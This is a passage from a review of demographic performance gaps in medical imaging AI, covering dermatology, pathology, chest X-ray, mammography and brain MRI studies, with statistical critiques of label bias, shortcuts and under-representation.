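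| | AUC, types I–II (95% interval) | AUC, types V–VI (95% interval) | Sensitivity, I–II / V–VI | False positive rate, I–II / V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 (0.55–0.73) | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) | 0.41 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 (0.50–0.71) | 0.50 (0.41–0.58) | 0.69 / 0.23 | 0.62 / 0.32 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 (0.63–0.79) | 0.57 (0.48–0.67) | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Dermatologists | 0.75 (0.68–0.81) | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) | 0.84 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.21 |

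For two of the algorithms, the gap in sensitivity is too large to be due to chance. DeepDerm detected 34 of 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of 48 on dark skin, and ModelDerm detected 20 and 6 of the same cancers. Both also produced fewer false alarms on dark skin, so part of the difference is a shift in scores like that found in chest X-rays. HAM 10000 has almost no gap at its threshold, but only because it classified nearly every lesion as benign.

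The evidence for a ranking gap is weaker. With so few cancers, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.047. Chance would therefore produce an average gap of 0.05, and a gap would have to reach about 0.13 to be significant. ModelDerm's 0.09 and DeepDerm's 0.11 fall short. HAM 10000's 0.15 is significant, but not after a Bonferroni correction for three algorithms. All three gaps are in the same direction, but they are not independent evidence because each algorithm ranked the same 97 cancers.

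For a patient with dark skin, the algorithms' poor performance on all skin types may matter more than the gap between them. The algorithms had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.94 on their original test data. On DDI, their AUCs were at least 0.20 lower even for light skin, a larger difference than any of the gaps between skin types. The change of hospital is probably not the main reason for the drop, at least for DeepDerm. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that DeepDerm's training data included images from the same sites as DDI. However, the lesions in DDI are an unusual selection, because doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that is obviously harmless.

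### Rare cancers on dark skin

The matched groups still differed greatly in cancer type. Of the 48 cancers on dark skin, 32 were uncommon types, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. The uncommon types include Kaposi sarcoma and mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma that can look like eczema. The algorithms had been trained mostly on common cancers, so the comparison by skin tone is partly a comparison between common and uncommon ones.

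Daneshjou and colleagues repeated the test on common diseases alone. ModelDerm's AUC was 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark skin, and the dermatologists' was 0.80 and 0.81. Gaps remained for DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and HAM 10000 (0.75 and 0.62). But the common diseases included only 16 cancers on dark skin. With so few, an AUC gap of up to about 0.18 would not be statistically significant, so it is impossible to tell whether these two gaps are real.

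Rare diseases don't explain all of DeepDerm's gap in sensitivity, at least at this threshold. Among common diseases, it found 30 of 42 cancers on light skin and 5 of 16 on dark skin (p ≈ 0.007 by Fisher's exact test, which the study uses for sensitivity).

*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) also found a small skin tone effect on DDI, but argues that unfamiliar diseases matter more when a model is used on new patients. It cites an earlier analysis of a commercial teledermatology system in which the mix of conditions, rather than demographics, explained the differences in error. In a broader 2026 re-test, Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference by skin type in AUC, sensitivity or false positive rate for any of eight dermatology models.

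Skin tone may also be a poor description of what makes a lesion hard to see. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) studied models that trace a lesion's outline rather than diagnose it. Their performance was only weakly related to Fitzpatrick type, with correlations mostly below 0.2 in absolute value. In one dataset, the colour difference between the lesion and the surrounding skin was related to every measure of performance. If the same is true of diagnosis, a pale lesion on light skin could be as difficult as a dark one on dark skin, and averages by skin type would hide the difficulty of both.

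### What fine-tuning changed

Daneshjou and colleagues next trained DeepDerm and HAM 10000 further on DDI. They used 60% of the images for training, 20% to choose the final model and 20% to test it, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The three parts of each split had the same proportions of skin types and malignant lesions.

| | AUC, types I–II | AUC, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm, before | 0.61 | 0.50 |
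| DeepDerm, after | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000, before | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| HAM 10000, after | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The improvement on dark skin is large, at 0.20 or more. These models come closest to what ERM would produce on diverse data, because they were trained on all skin types and on the same kind of lesions as the test set. Their AUC was slightly higher on dark skin than on light skin.

Fine-tuning may not have made performance equal. The published intervals, such as 0.69 to 0.80 for DeepDerm on dark skin, describe variation between the 20 splits, but every split draws on the same 97 cancers. Accounting for this small sample of cancers, the difference between the two AUCs is uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction, so a gap of 0.10 could still exist. Fine-tuning also taught the models about both rare cancers and dark skin, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

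Daneshjou and colleagues changed only DeepDerm's training method, trying three methods meant to reduce differences between groups, including group distributionally robust optimisation. Its AUC on dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. They concluded that the problem was a lack of diverse training data. The results fit that explanation, but they had defined the groups by image source and diagnosis, not by skin type, and a method that uses skin type directly might have done better.

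After fine-tuning, both models had a higher AUC on dark skin than the dermatologists' 0.62. The comparison favours the models because they had trained on biopsy results from the same collection, while the dermatologists saw only the photographs, without the medical history or examination they would normally rely on. The dermatologists' AUC was also calculated from three votes per image, which allow only four possible scores and leave many ties.

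The dermatologists' results also matter because many developers use doctors' opinions of photographs as training labels. The three dermatologists together missed 60% of the cancers on dark skin and 16% of those on light skin. Among common diseases, they missed 38% of the cancers on dark skin and 7% of those on light skin. A model trained on such labels would learn to classify many cancers on dark skin as benign. Daneshjou and colleagues could measure this label bias only because they had biopsies.

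### ISIC2020: accuracy without ranking

Sutariya and Petersen fine-tuned a ResNet50 by ERM on 80% of ISIC2020, a large public collection of dermoscopic images, and tested it on the other 20%. They first removed duplicates and split the data so that no lesion appeared in both parts. They used the share of malignant lesions in the data as the decision threshold.

In the skin lesion demonstration of the *meval* toolbox, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups but AUC did not. Fewer than 2% of the lesions in ISIC2020 are malignant, so accuracy depends almost entirely on false positives. If the model gives higher scores to patients in a subgroup with more melanoma, false positives will be more common in that subgroup.

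The AUC result is less certain, since a fifth of the collection contains only a little over 100 malignant lesions to divide among the subgroups. It also doesn't measure gaps between skin tones, because ISIC2020 has no skin type labels. But it is a useful check on dermatology studies that report only accuracy, including Groh and colleagues'.

### Race in pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, usually stained pink and purple. Computers can also analyse the slides once they are scanned. Unlike a photograph of skin, a slide gives a human expert no obvious sign of the patient's race.

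In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Vaidya, Chen and colleagues nevertheless reported large performance gaps between racial groups. They trained models on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour samples from many hospitals, and the EBRAINS brain tumour atlas, both of which contain mostly white patients. They tested the models on slides from more than 4,300 patients in TCGA and at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Boston. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* describes the study.

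The models did better on white than on Black patients in all three tasks. The gap was 3.7 percentage points for identifying breast cancer subtypes, 10.9 for identifying lung cancer subtypes, and 16 for predicting whether a glioma, a type of brain tumour, has a mutation in the gene IDH1. This mutation affects the choice of treatment.

Whether these gaps exceed chance depends mostly on the number of Black patients in each test, because the white groups are much larger. If the models are right about 80% of the time and the white result is nearly exact, a gap of $g$ is significant only if the number of Black patients is more than about

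$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{g^2}$$

That gives roughly 450 patients for breast cancer, 50 for lung cancer and 25 for glioma. The numbers would be about the same if the gaps were differences in AUC, assuming an average AUC of 0.85 and patients split evenly between the two classes. Chance is therefore a more plausible explanation for the breast gap than for the lung gap. The glioma gap is the largest, but a few patients could account for much of it if the group was very small. Mass General Brigham lists small groups as a limitation of the study.

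Giving underrepresented patients more weight in training reduced the gaps only slightly. The image encoder is the pretrained network that summarises each piece of the slide. Replacing it with a stronger one trained on many more images reduced the gaps further, though some remained. This suggests that the gaps arose partly because the weaker encoders captured too little about the tissue, and not only because the training data included few Black patients.

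The source hospital is also a possible confounder in the training data. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, explain that hospitals contributing to TCGA differ in their patients and in the appearance of their slides. Networks can recognise the hospital from a slide even after common corrections for staining differences. If most Black patients' slides came from a few hospitals, a model could do worse on those slides because of how the hospitals prepared tissue. Tests at a separate hospital network remove the overlap between training and test hospitals but introduce new differences.

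### FAIR-Path: gaps in 29% of tasks

In a study published in *Cell Reports Medicine* in December 2025, a team led by Kun-Hsing Yu at Harvard Medical School tested four pathology models on slides covering 20 cancer types. According to Caruso, in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, the models were worse at distinguishing lung cancer subtypes in African American patients and in men, and breast cancer subtypes in younger patients. Performance gaps between patient groups occurred in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks.

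According to Chen and colleagues' summary, a task counted if it showed a statistically significant difference by race, gender or age. That is stricter than MEDFAIR's comparison, which showed any distance from the line of equality as bias. How far the 29% of tasks with a gap exceeds chance depends on how many tests were run on each task. With three independent tests at the 5% level, one for each attribute, 14% of tasks would show a gap by chance. With seven uncorrected tests per task, the figure would be 30%, about what the team found. The other 71% of tasks may also include real gaps in small groups that did not reach significance.

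The team proposed three causes: fewer training slides from some groups, cancers that are more common in one group than another, and mutations that the models use as clues but that are rarer in some groups. They then added a term to the training objective so that the models would separate cancer types more clearly and demographic groups less. This method, called FAIR-Path, reduced the disparities by about 88%. This suggests that many of the original gaps came from how the models had learned the task rather than from slides that were impossible to read correctly.

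Yu attributes the gaps to models inferring demographic information from slides and relying on it for diagnosis. Chen and colleagues tested whether networks can infer self-reported race, using 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients at Mount Sinai in New York, where one centralised service stains and scans the tissue. The networks could do so, but not very well. The AUC averaged 0.66 across 25 organs, ranging from 0.53 for the pancreas to 0.79 for skin. Training on equal numbers from each race group lowered the average by only 0.02, so the signal does not come mainly from unequal group sizes. But a model that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to diagnose cancer, and Chen and colleagues did not compare diagnostic accuracy between groups.

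## Experiments that change the training data to see whether the gap moves

Comparisons of subgroup performance with group size can give conflicting results, though many researchers conclude from them that smaller groups do worse because they are small. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports consistently poorer results for younger and older patients, who are rare in the training data. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which tested models that generate text from chest X-rays, found that white patients, the largest racial group in MIMIC-CXR, never had the best results, while Black patients almost always did, despite having less than half as many images.

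Researchers can get firmer evidence by changing one property of the training data, such as the share of women or the accuracy of one group's labels, and testing the resulting models on the same patients. If the gap hardly changes, that property is probably not its main cause.

### The share of women in chest X-ray training

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained a DenseNet-121 on sets of ChestX-ray14 images in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% came from women. They kept the number of images constant and gave both sexes the same number of cases of each disease, so neither sample size nor prevalence could explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits.

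Networks had lower AUCs for women when trained only on men than when trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. When one sex made up 25% of the training data, its average AUC was significantly lower than when it made up 50%. Increasing its share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference. The same tendency appeared with two other network designs and in CheXpert.

A group therefore seems to gain much more from its first images than from later ones. Women account for 44% of the images in ChestX-ray14 and about 40% in CheXpert, both close to the share above which further increases stopped helping. The exact p values warrant some caution because the tests treat the 20 splits as independent, even though the splits draw on the same patients.

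This experiment compares women's results across training sets, so it shows that models perform better on women when the training data include women, but not that they perform as well on women as on men once the data are balanced. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) examined the gap between women and men directly in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. They trained a separate ResNet50 for each disease on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women, and used one image per patient because a few patients had more than a hundred.

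If the share of women in the training data were the only cause of the gap, the network would perform better on whichever sex it was trained on. Most combinations of disease and dataset did not show this pattern. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the network had a higher AUC for men than for women in ChestX-ray14, even when trained only on women. The trend was reversed in CheXpert.

A gap that reverses between hospitals is hard to explain by anatomy. Weng and colleagues also tested whether the gap arises because breast tissue hides part of the lungs, by cropping the lower two fifths off every image. Performance fell slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. They then took the pneumothorax networks trained on each collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only on ChestX-ray14 images, whichever collection the network had trained on, so something about those images is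 probably the cause.

### Chest drains and the pneumothorax gap

A likely candidate is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat pneumothorax. A network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found that drains were not equally common in men and women:

| Images with a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
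| ChestX-ray14, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

In ChestX-ray14, the shortcut finds more of the ill men than of the ill women. In CheXpert, it works equally well on ill patients of both sexes but causes more false alarms in men. This would explain why the gap changes direction. Suppose a model looked only for drains, which $d_1$ of the patients with pneumothorax have and $d_0$ of those without. Its AUC would be

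$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(d_1 - d_0)$$

For CheXpert, that gives 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, a gap of 0.04 that has nothing to do with the lungs.

Olesen and colleagues found a significant difference in AUC between the sexes on CheXpert test images with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not after making drains equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). The drain labels cover only 972 CheXpert images and come partly from non-experts, so a smaller gap may remain. Still, the result accounts for a gap that balancing the sexes in training had failed to remove, since a network trained on equal numbers of men and women can still learn to use drains as a shortcut.

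Olesen and colleagues suspect a similar problem with ECG cables and atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Among images without atelectasis, cables were visible in 95% of the labelled images that the network handled worst and in 10% of those it handled best. They did not test whether this produces a gap between the sexes.

### Brain scans and skin lesions

Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, repeated the sex-ratio experiment with brain MRI from the ADNI collection. Each training and validation set had 379 people, 34% of them with Alzheimer's disease, and the share of women varied from 0% to 100% across sets. They trained 50 convolutional networks on the full scans and 125 logistic regressions, which are simple statistical models, using only age and three measured brain volumes.

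The sex ratio had no significant effect on the logistic regressions. The networks tended to improve for both sexes when the training data included more women, contrary to the chest X-ray pattern. All three significant effects came from a harder task that the networks had not been trained for: predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's. One was a higher AUC for men. Petersen and colleagues suggest that differences in how the disease progresses may make women's scans more useful training examples, but they did not test this.

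The results for age were closer to what one would expect. Petersen and colleagues divided patients at age 73 and varied the share of younger patients in the training data. Training on only younger patients, rather than none, raised accuracy for younger patients by 7 points in one test and 8 in another. Most of the other age effects were not significant.

Training on balanced data can also leave a large gap. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) selected 216 women and 216 men from ADNI with matching ages and equal numbers of Alzheimer's cases. The average AUC over 50 trained networks was 0.950 for women and 0.862 for men. Clinical scores showed little difference in disease severity between the sexes.

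The published p values for the differences in accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are very small, but their calculation assumes that all 50 training runs are independent. There were only 63 Alzheimer's patients of each sex. Even if the tests had covered every patient once, the Hanley-McNeil formula would give the AUC difference a standard error of about 0.037, and the gap of 0.088 would have a p value of about 0.02. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

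In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet50 networks on datasets with seven different sex ratios. AUC was higher for men when most of the training images came from men. It was about equal for both sexes when 50%, 75% or 95% of the images came from women, and higher for women only when the training data included no men. The researchers note that an earlier study found no significant sex gap in a commercial network trained on over 150,000 images, mostly of men. They suggest that a large dataset protects the smaller group, in which case the number of women's images may matter more than their share.

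The age gap persisted in all three age mixes that Raumanns and colleagues tried. AUC was highest for patients aged 50 or under and lowest for those over 80, even when the training data contained about 120 images of the youngest group and 820 of the oldest. Older skin has more wrinkles and pigment changes, which may hide the signs of cancer. The study has no significance tests, and the mix with mostly older patients had only half as many images as the one with mostly younger patients. But neither problem easily explains why the youngest group did best with so few training images.

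### Why harm from wrong labels depends on what the image reveals

Researchers can also leave the patients as they are and change their diagnoses. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, first measured subgroup separability, which is how well a network can tell from an image which group the patient belongs to. They trained networks to predict the group instead of the disease, and obtained these AUCs:

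| Dataset | Sex | Age (under 60 or not) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (retina) | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin) | – | – | 0.891 |
| CheXpert (chest X-ray) | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

They then imitated underdiagnosis by changing 25% of the positive labels in one group to negative. They left the labels of the other group and the test set unchanged.

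A short calculation shows why separability should matter. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of disease for image $x$, and suppose it is the same in both groups. Let $w(x)$ be the probability that the image comes from the mislabelled group. In that group only 75% of the diseased patients keep a positive label, so the probability of a positive label is

$$(1-w(x))\,p(x) + w(x)\cdot 0.75\,p(x) = p(x)\,\big[1 - 0.25\,w(x)\big]$$

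ERM fits the labels, so the network's score approaches this value rather than $p(x)$.

If the groups are fully separable, $w(x)$ is 1 for the mislabelled group and 0 for the other, so only the mislabelled group's scores fall, by a quarter. At a decision threshold of 0.5, the network then misses patients in that group whose true probability of disease is between 0.50 and 0.67.

If the image contains no information about the group, $w(x)$ is the group's share of the patients. With a share of 20%, every score falls by 5%, and the network misses patients in both groups whose true probability is between 0.50 and 0.53. The total harm is similar but spread across both groups, so an audit would find no gap between them even though one group's labels are biased.

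In either case, the order of the scores within each group stays the same, so random mislabelling of this kind creates a threshold gap but no ranking gap. The race gap for "No Finding" in chest X-rays has the same form, although a real difference in prevalence would produce it too.

The results broadly agreed with the theory. Jones and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in the five dataset-attribute pairs with separability below 0.9. In the six chest X-ray pairs, the mislabelled group's accuracy fell more as separability rose, while the other group's accuracy mostly stayed steady.

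However, the datasets also differ in disease prevalence. About 91% of the CheXpert images show disease, compared with about 14% in HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k. Changing a quarter of one group's positive labels therefore altered about 9% of all labels in the CheXpert sex experiment, but less than 1% in the Fitzpatrick17k experiment. Missing an extra tenth of the diseased patients would lower accuracy by about 9 percentage points in CheXpert, but only 1 point in Fitzpatrick17k. Some of the apparent effect of separability may come from these differences.

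Jones and colleagues also measured how much information about patient group the disease networks encoded. Networks trained on biased labels encoded more of it when the images contained more, but networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found a similar effect in networks that outline structures in an image. The groups became easier to separate as label errors increased. Readable group membership can therefore be a sign of label bias as well as a condition for that bias to cause a gap.

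Patient groups are harder to tell apart in pathology images. Chen and colleagues report average AUCs of 0.83 for predicting sex, 0.73 for age and 0.66 for race. If slides from some racial groups had more wrong diagnoses in the training data, much of the resulting loss of accuracy would probably be spread over all patients, so a comparison between groups would understate it.

### Mislabelled mammograms

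Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, used a single dataset to avoid differences between datasets. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify mammograms as showing dense or non-dense breast tissue. They grouped the images by the manufacturer of the X-ray machine, with 89% from Hologic, 8% from GE and 3% from Fujifilm. These groups were separable, as a network could identify the manufacturer with an AUC of 1.00. For comparison, they also divided the same images at random into three equal groups, which no network could tell apart.

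In each experiment they took the patients in the lower of the two dense categories within one group and changed the labels of 30% of them to non-dense. They set the decision threshold so that the overall false positive rate on the validation data was 10%. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with validation labels that had the same errors as the training data. Sensitivity on correctly labelled test images was as follows:

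| Group with wrong labels | Validation labels | Fujifilm | GE | Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Fujifilm | Correct | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GE | Correct | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Hologic | Correct | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Fujifilm | Wrong | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GE | Wrong | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Hologic | Wrong | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

When a small group had the wrong labels, its own sensitivity dropped and the others' barely changed. Its false positive rate also fell, which again suggests that its scores had shifted downwards. When one of the random groups was mislabelled, sensitivity in all three stayed at 0.91 if the validation labels were correct and fell to 0.83 if they were wrong. This fits the calculation above. Here the dataset and the task stay the same, so prevalence can't explain the contrast.

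The drop to 0.52 for Hologic comes from the threshold. The label changes add about 23,000 dense images to roughly 96,000 non-dense ones, so 19% of the images labelled non-dense are actually dense. At a threshold where only 10% of these images score positive, the network can detect at most about half of the dense ones. Correctly labelled dense images look much the same, so the network misses about half of them too. With correct validation labels, the same training errors lowered Hologic's sensitivity by only 0.02. A developer with a limited budget for expert relabelling might therefore do well to relabel the validation set first.

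Stanley and colleagues tested only one rate of error, with errors in one direction, and only groups defined by machines. Patient groups are rarely as easy to separate, although sex in chest X-rays comes close.

### Three causal patterns and their remedies

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, distinguish three ways in which group membership can become informative about the recorded diagnosis:

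- In a presentation disparity, the disease looks different in different groups. Hospitals in one area may refer patients for ultrasound later than hospitals elsewhere, so their scans show more advanced disease.
- A prevalence disparity is what Bernhardt and colleagues call a prevalence shift. Unequal access to healthcare can create one between racial groups in the data.
- An annotation disparity is the same as an annotation shift, and can arise when labelling software reads reports in one language less accurately than in another.

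Suppose a model misses 30% of cases in one group and 20% in another. If the first group's scans show earlier disease, the developer needs more early examples or better images. If the disease really is rarer in that group, the model's scores may need no correction. But if it only seems rarer because ill people could not reach the hospital, the scores will be too low wherever access is better. If the labels are wrong, experts have to correct them, including those in the test set, before anyone can measure the gap accurately.

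The data alone cannot show which case applies. Jones and Glocker note that opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well, so every method of correction relies on assumptions from outside the dataset. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists disagreed about equally often in every subgroup and concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause of the gaps in its chest X-ray model. But similar rates of disagreement do not rule out label errors that affect one group more, because radiologists who all overlook the same disease in that group would agree with each other.

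Some developers try to avoid the problem by removing all group information from the network's internal representation. Jones and Glocker prove that this cannot improve predictions when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. ERM keeps only the group information that helps to predict the training labels. That information also helps on such test data, so removing it can only make predictions worse. This is one explanation for why such methods did not outperform ERM in MEDFAIR.

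Removing group information can also create a gap. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that if two groups differ in prevalence, equal score distributions lead to unequal error rates. Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, and the model classifies 15% of each group as positive. It misses at least a quarter of the ill patients in A and wrongly classifies at least 5 of every 90 healthy patients in B as positive.

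Removing group information can work if the bias in the training data is absent where the model will be used. Jones and Glocker trained models on biased data and tested them on unbiased data. When the groups were easy to tell apart from the images, removing group information improved results for the disadvantaged group without harming the other. When they were hard to tell apart, results were substantially worse for both groups.

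### How much of a gap under-representation explains

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025) compared the effects of missing patients and wrong labels in the same datasets. They removed some or all of one group's training images, or changed some or all of its positive labels to negative, and tested on unaltered data. The table gives the gap in sensitivity, averaged over ten training runs.

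| Change to the training data | ChestX-ray14, men minus women | Fitzpatrick17k, light minus dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the group's images removed | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| All of the group's images removed | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 20% of the group's positive labels changed | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 80% of the group's positive labels changed | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| All of the group's positive labels changed | 0.48 | 0.28 |

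Mislabelling one in five diseased women produced a larger gap than removing all women from the training data. In Fitzpatrick17k, removing all images of dark skin had no significant effect, but that result is less certain because the test set contains only about 60 diseased images of dark skin. The comparison also favours label bias as an explanation because it uses sensitivity at a threshold, which changes a lot when wrong labels lower a whole group's scores. Comparing AUC might give a different result. The experiment also doesn't show how common such label errors are in practice.

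Ceccon and colleagues argue that if a group's labels are slightly biased, it can be better to leave the group out of training. Their image results don't establish this. With 20% of the positive labels changed, leaving out patients with dark skin narrowed the gap by 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and leaving out women widened it by 0.03.

Under-representation probably explains little of the gap between the sexes in the commonly used datasets. Leaving all women out of the training data raised the sensitivity gap in ChestX-ray14 by only 0.05, and the full dataset is already close to balanced. Shortcuts such as chest drains explain more of the pneumothorax gap, and the Alzheimer's gap was present even after training on balanced data.

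There is less evidence on race because none of these experiments varied the racial mix of the diagnostic training data, although Lotfinia and colleagues varied the data used to pretrain the encoder. Black patients make up only about 7% of CheXpert, well below the 25% share at which Larrazabal and colleagues still measured a lower AUC for the underrepresented sex. But the AUCs for "No Finding" are nearly equal across racial groups, so a shortage of training images is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap in missed disease. A shortage probably matters more when a group is almost absent and its diseases look different from those in the training images, as with dark skin in the dermatology algorithms that improved after fine-tuning.

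## Whether a gap measured in one hospital holds in another

The distribution of chest drains differed between ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, and so did the direction of the pneumothorax gap between the sexes. Hospitals also differ in their patients, machines and labels, so a gap may appear at one hospital but not at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), which extends their preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023).

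### The datasets and models

The main experiments use six collections of chest X-rays, in which the findings are far from equally common:

| Collection | Location | Images | "No Finding" | Effusion | Pneumothorax | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| ChestX-ray14 | Bethesda | 112,120 | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
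| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | – | – | 28.4% | – |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 22.6% |

Yang and colleagues trained a separate DenseNet-121 for each of the four labels. They repeated this for every combination of four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds, which made 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, 576 of them with ERM. They also trained models on CheXpert, on 32,259 skin images from ISIC and on 6,800 retinal photographs from ODIR.

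The comparison for each attribute was between two subgroups. In MIMIC-CXR, the smallest subgroup was Black women, with 5,027 test images, so chance has little influence on large gaps there. In ISIC and ODIR, each subgroup had at least 100 images, but far fewer of those may show disease.

The researchers chose the decision threshold that gave the highest F1 score, separately for each dataset, task, method and attribute. From the 12 settings, they kept the one with the highest worst-group AUC on validation data. Because this selection used the patients' sensitive attributes, even the ERM models had some protection against gaps.

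### Gaps at the training hospital

For "No Finding", the researchers compared false positive rates, which are underdiagnosis rates. For the other chest labels and for retinopathy, they compared false negative rates, the share of diseased patients the model misses. The ERM models had these gaps on test data from the source they were trained on:

| Data and task | Attribute | Measure | Gap in percentage points |
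|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, largest gap in any task | Age | Missed disease | About 30 |
| MIMIC-CXR, enlarged heart | Age | False negative rate | 20 |
| CheXpert, "No Finding" | Sex | False positive rate | 0.1, not significant |
| ODIR, retinopathy | Age | False negative rate | 43 |
| ODIR, retinopathy | Sex | False negative rate | 3 |
| ISIC, "No Finding" | Age and sex | False positive rate | Under 2 |

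Age gaps are large in two of the three image types and nearly absent in the third. But these are all threshold gaps, and prevalence differs greatly by age. In MIMIC-CXR, 22.9% of images from patients over 80 show an enlarged heart, compared with 6.8% from those aged 18 to 40. If a model had an AUC of 0.85 in both groups and its scores correctly reflected this difference, then under the same normal curves as before, a threshold that missed 30% of cases in the older group would miss about 67% in the younger one. A gap of 20 points therefore doesn't show that the model is worse at detecting the disease in either group.

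Yang and colleagues tried to rule out prevalence as the cause of the gaps by balancing the test set for age, race and disease. Some gaps shrank, including the age gap for an enlarged heart, but significant gaps remained, and they concluded that prevalence was not the only cause. This check is weaker than it looks, because removing diseased patients from a group at random leaves its false negative rate unchanged on average, and balancing the test set does not change what the model learned from unbalanced training data.

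### Encoded demographic information and the size of the gap

Yang and colleagues measured how strongly a model encodes a patient's age group, sex or race. They froze the trained network and trained a logistic regression to predict each attribute from the numbers the network calculates just before its diagnosis. They used the AUC of that prediction as the measure of encoding strength.

Models that encoded age, race or sex more strongly had larger gaps between the corresponding patient groups. The correlation was 0.82 for "No Finding" and age, 0.81 for "No Finding" and the combination of sex and race, 0.81 for an enlarged heart and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex. Judging by the published p values, each correlation is based on roughly 24 to 34 models.

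Yang and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that models use demographic shortcuts, though they acknowledge that a model may encode an attribute without using it. There are at least two other possible explanations. First, a training setting that makes a network pick up less detail of every kind could both weaken its age signal and shrink its gap. Second, disease is itself a clue to age. In MIMIC-CXR, 64% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 have the "No Finding" label, compared with 23% from those over 80. This label alone would separate the two age groups with an AUC of 0.70. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* argues more generally that a network can reveal group membership even if it encodes only signs of disease.

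A better test is to remove the information and measure how performance changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this on MIMIC-CXR with six pretrained image encoders. They subtracted the part of each encoder's output that a linear model could predict from an attribute, then retrained the classifier. Sex could be predicted from the encoders' output with an AUC of 0.94, but removing it lowered the AUC for chest findings by less than 0.001. Removing race lowered it by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict from the output, yet removing it lowered the AUC by 0.018.

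Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, also found that how strongly a model encodes race is a poor guide to its performance gaps. They built classifiers on different layers of one encoder. Race was hardest to predict from the early layers (AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for the late layers), but diagnostic classifiers built on those early layers had the largest differences in AUC between subgroups.

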